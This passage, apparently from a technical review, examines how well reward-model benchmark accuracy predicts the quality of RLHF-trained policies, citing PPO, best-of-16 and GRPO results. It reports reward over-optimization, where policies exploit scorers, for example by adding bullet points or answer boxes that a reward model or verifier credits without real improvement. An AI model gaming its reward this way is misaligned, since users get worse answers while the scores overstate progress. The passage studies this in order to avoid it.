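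| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu 3, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu 3, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu 3, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores span 19 points, but the policies' scores span only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine. Across the nine, benchmark scores correlate at about 0.7 with the best-of-16 results and about −0.25 with the PPO results. With so few models, −0.25 is indistinguishable from zero.

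Accuracy did matter at low benchmark scores. The worst reward model scored 6.1, far below guessing, and PPO with it lowered the policy's average to 38.0. Above a score of about 50, higher accuracy had no visible benefit. But Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each policy saved during training, which may hide differences that appear later in a run.

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with them raised the policy's average by at most 2.3 points, compared with more than 5 points for every reward model in the first row. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference policy did not eliminate the difference. Both families come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training.

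Some of these runs used the same labels and training settings but started from different models. A reward model built from Tulu 3 scored 67.9 on the benchmark and produced a policy that averaged 60.4. Two built from Llama scored higher, at about 72, but their policies averaged lower, at 54.5 and 55.8. The value of a set of labels therefore depends on which model the developer turns into a reward model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top-ranked reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

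### Choosing an answer and training on the reward

Best-of-16 results were much easier to predict than PPO results. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the best-of-16 average. The two tasks are similar because the reward model compares a few finished answers in both. Best-of-16 also limits the damage a scoring mistake can do.

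Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a strange answer that the policy gives once in a million times. The chance that it appears among 16 sampled answers is at most 16 in a million, so users will almost never see it. Reinforcement learning can raise the chance much further. If the strange answer's reward is 1 higher than every other answer's, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, as in Malik and colleagues' main runs, this factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the policy would give that answer more than 99% of the time. Training normally stops well before this point, but it moves the policy in that direction.

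The reward then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimization. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared both uses of a reward model, best-of-16 selection and PPO training, with six reward models and a policy of only half a billion parameters. The training had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and a language model judged how well the answers met each user's personal requirements. The starting policy averaged 0.14. Best-of-16 raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. PPO gave averages from 0.08 to 0.33, and two of the six trained policies scored below the starting policy.

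### Accurate rewards with too little spread

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap between rewards, which reward accuracy doesn't measure. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that RLHF results also depend on how much the reward varies among the policy's own answers to a prompt.

Take the question about red wine on a carpet again. Suppose the policy recommends blotting with probability $p$ and scrubbing otherwise, and write $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameter that training adjusts. The expected reward is $p\,r_{\text{blot}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{scrub}}$, and its slope is

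$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{blot}} - r_{\text{scrub}}).$$

When $p$ is 0.1, the slope is 0.09 if the rewards are 1 and 0, but only 0.0018 if they are 0.51 and 0.49. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but at the same step size the policy needs about fifty times as many steps to learn to recommend blotting with the second.

A less accurate reward model can even improve a policy faster. Suppose there is a third answer, bleach, which is worse than scrubbing, and the policy gives all three equally often. One reward model scores blotting, scrubbing and bleach at 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, which is the right order. Another scores them at 1, 0 and 0.1, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. The upward push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For blotting, this is 0.007 with the accurate reward model and 0.21 with the other. The less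 accurate model also makes bleach rarer more quickly, even though it scores bleach above scrubbing.

If the scores had the same narrow spread on every prompt, a developer could multiply them all by fifty, but a single multiplier does not help when the spread differs between prompts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another common algorithm, divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers to a prompt. This speeds up learning where the spread is small, but it also magnifies any noise in the scores. When choosing prompts for reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues favoured those on which the reward model's scores varied widely.

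The spread in scores also has to separate good answers from bad ones. If a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" will train the policy to answer "red" every time. One part of RewardBench 2 therefore tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

Validation loss depends on the size of the reward gap, so a label score based on it can credit labels for widening a gap that is already correct, whereas a score based on accuracy would not.

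### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing one. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests in mathematics, science, coding and conversation kept rising with Qwen3-14B as the reward model but collapsed with RRM-32B.

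Lai and colleagues blame correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and happens to contain bullet points, and the other is clinical. A reward model prefers the sympathetic reply but gives the bullet points as its reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

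To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro compared each critique with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset in the HelpSteer series, RRM-32B gave the right verdict on 74.7% of pairs, but its reasons were wrong for 59.0% of those, so it got both the verdict and the reasons right on only 30.6% of pairs. Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict on 74.1% of pairs and got both right on 44.5%.

Across seven reward models, the policies' results correlated with ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 at 0.366 and with the stricter measure at 0.947. This difference is uncertain because there are only seven models and their accuracies all lie between 72.9% and 76.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 for the first correlation and from about 0.7 to 1.0 for the second.

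RRM-32B also strongly affects the result. The published scores of the other six reward models give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Accuracy predicted the results of those six fairly well, but it did not identify RRM-32B as the one that would make a policy collapse, which is the failure a developer most needs to avoid.

Rewarding a model only for the right verdict can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The same training raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs from 82.7% to 89.2%. But a policy trained with this more accurate reward model averaged 57.6, compared with 58.1 for a policy trained with the original Qwen3-8B as the reward model.

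Lai and colleagues got better policies by rewarding a reward model's verdict only when its reasons also matched the reference explanation. Policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 when the reward model was trained on verdicts alone. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 61.7 and 59.4. The method needs a reference explanation for every pair, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of them. An ordinary preference label records only the choice, so the reward model may still have to infer the reason even when the label is perfectly faithful.

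### Tests that resemble the policy's task

Most reward models give a score without reasons, but researchers can edit a response and see whether the score changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, using answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. The best reward models' scores changed a lot when an edit altered the cultural content, but only a little when it removed the name of the culture, rephrased a sentence or switched to another language. Weaker reward models showed the opposite pattern.

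They also built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about the everyday knowledge, values, safety and language of ten cultures. They used GRPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, Malik and colleagues' starting policy, with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the policies did on multilingual cultural tasks, while their scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

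Much of this difference is probably because CARB matches the task more closely than M-RewardBench, which covers general skills. GPT-4o may also account for some of the link, because Zhang and colleagues used it both to help build CARB and to rate many of the policies' answers.

A benchmark's correlation with policy results also depends on the range of reward models compared. Among Malik and colleagues' nine good reward models built from Tulu 3, the correlation with PPO results is −0.25. Adding the three trained on flipped labels raises it to 0.88. A benchmark can therefore correlate strongly with policy results because it identifies terrible reward models, and still be no help in choosing between two decent ones. Label filtering usually involves choosing between decent models, because removing a few per cent of the labels seldom turns a good reward model into a terrible one.

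Ma and colleagues designed Personalized RewardBench for an even narrower task. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two good answers to a user's question, but only one meets that user's personal requirements. They report that the benchmark predicts the ranking of policies after PPO with a normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

That NDCG score is less impressive than it sounds, because NDCG gives the top place most of the weight. A ranking of six reward models that has the right winner and the other five in reverse order still scores 0.90. The rank correlation was only 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16. The most accurate reward model produced the best policy, but the least accurate, which was right on 54% of pairs, produced the second best, and one that was right on 66% produced the worst. Two earlier personalisation benchmarks had even lower rank correlations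 for PPO, at 0.03 and 0.14.

### When the policy outgrows the test

Held-out pairs are collected at one time, while the policy and its users keep changing. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of pairs from the September batch but only 57.2% of pairs from the October batch. Retraining with the October labels raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%. When Nie and colleagues used prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones, the policy's engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, rose by 10.6%.

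Version 12 of their model is a clear case of over-optimization in a real product. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. The reward model for internal test conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long randomised test with users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people engage, hardly changed.

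Nie and colleagues now treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning, and they keep the win rate below 65%. The next three versions brought gains again. One failure is weak evidence for that exact limit, but other developers could easily run the same check by comparing reward models trained on different data.

A policy's progress can also make a good scorer look bad. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a policy to solve school mathematics problems and put the answer in a box. One scorer checked only the box. To audit it, they calculated its AUC for separating fully successful answers from failed ones. If $q$ is the share of failed answers that do have a box, then

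$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ is the AUC against failures without a box, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC against failures with one. The scorer doesn't check the mathematics, so $A_{\text{cross}}$ is about 0.5. Before training, $q$ was 0.16 and the AUC was 0.92. The policy then learned to use the box almost every time, which raised $q$ to 0.96 and lowered the AUC to 0.51. The scorer now looked little better than chance, although it still recognised a missing box almost perfectly.

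A developer who trusts that AUC may damage the scorer by retraining it on the policy's latest answers. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with policies that design programs for analysing heart signals on small devices. At first, their scorers perfectly identified the programs that exceeded limits on time and memory. Retraining on new programs labelled for overall success lowered the AUC for this task to about 0.9 for neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for decision trees. Labelling the new programs for limit violations did not always prevent this drop, because so few of them exceeded the limits. Adding an equal number of older programs kept the AUC at 1.00.

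The same problem could affect preference labels, although a human preference is much more complex than a memory limit. Suppose a policy has stopped inventing web links. If the validation pairs all come from its recent answers, they contain no invented links, so the labels that trained the reward model to penalise such links will seem to contribute nothing. If a developer discards those labels and retrains, the policy may start inventing links again.

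### What a label score should predict

Validation loss is the practical choice for scoring single labels. Reward accuracy and best-of-16 results change only when two answers swap places in the ranking, so they provide no useful gradient for an influence score. The developer can still choose the validation pairs, and the evidence favours recent answers from the policy and some older failures. A small set may be enough, as it was for Min and colleagues. The scores should also come from a reward model built from the same starting model as the policy.

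Reward accuracy is a quick way to check the finished selection. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, so nearly all the time goes to retraining the reward model on the selected labels. Best-of-16 adds little time, because the developer can generate the answers once and reuse them for every reward model. The Shapley values for nine sources of preference data used a similar measure. Neither check shows what happens when a policy trains against the reward for thousands of steps.

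Only training a policy can show whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy, and the results are far too noisy for judging single labels. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the average scores of the policies trained with the nine good reward models had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If all of that is noise, detecting an improvement of 0.1 points would take roughly 250 training runs on each version of the data. A developer can realistically do a few runs that compare the selected labels with a random selection of the same size, and have people or a model that had no part in the training judge the resulting policies. These runs will miss small gains, but they can detect a serious failure, such as the drop of about 4 to 6 points caused by the mismatched Llama reward models.
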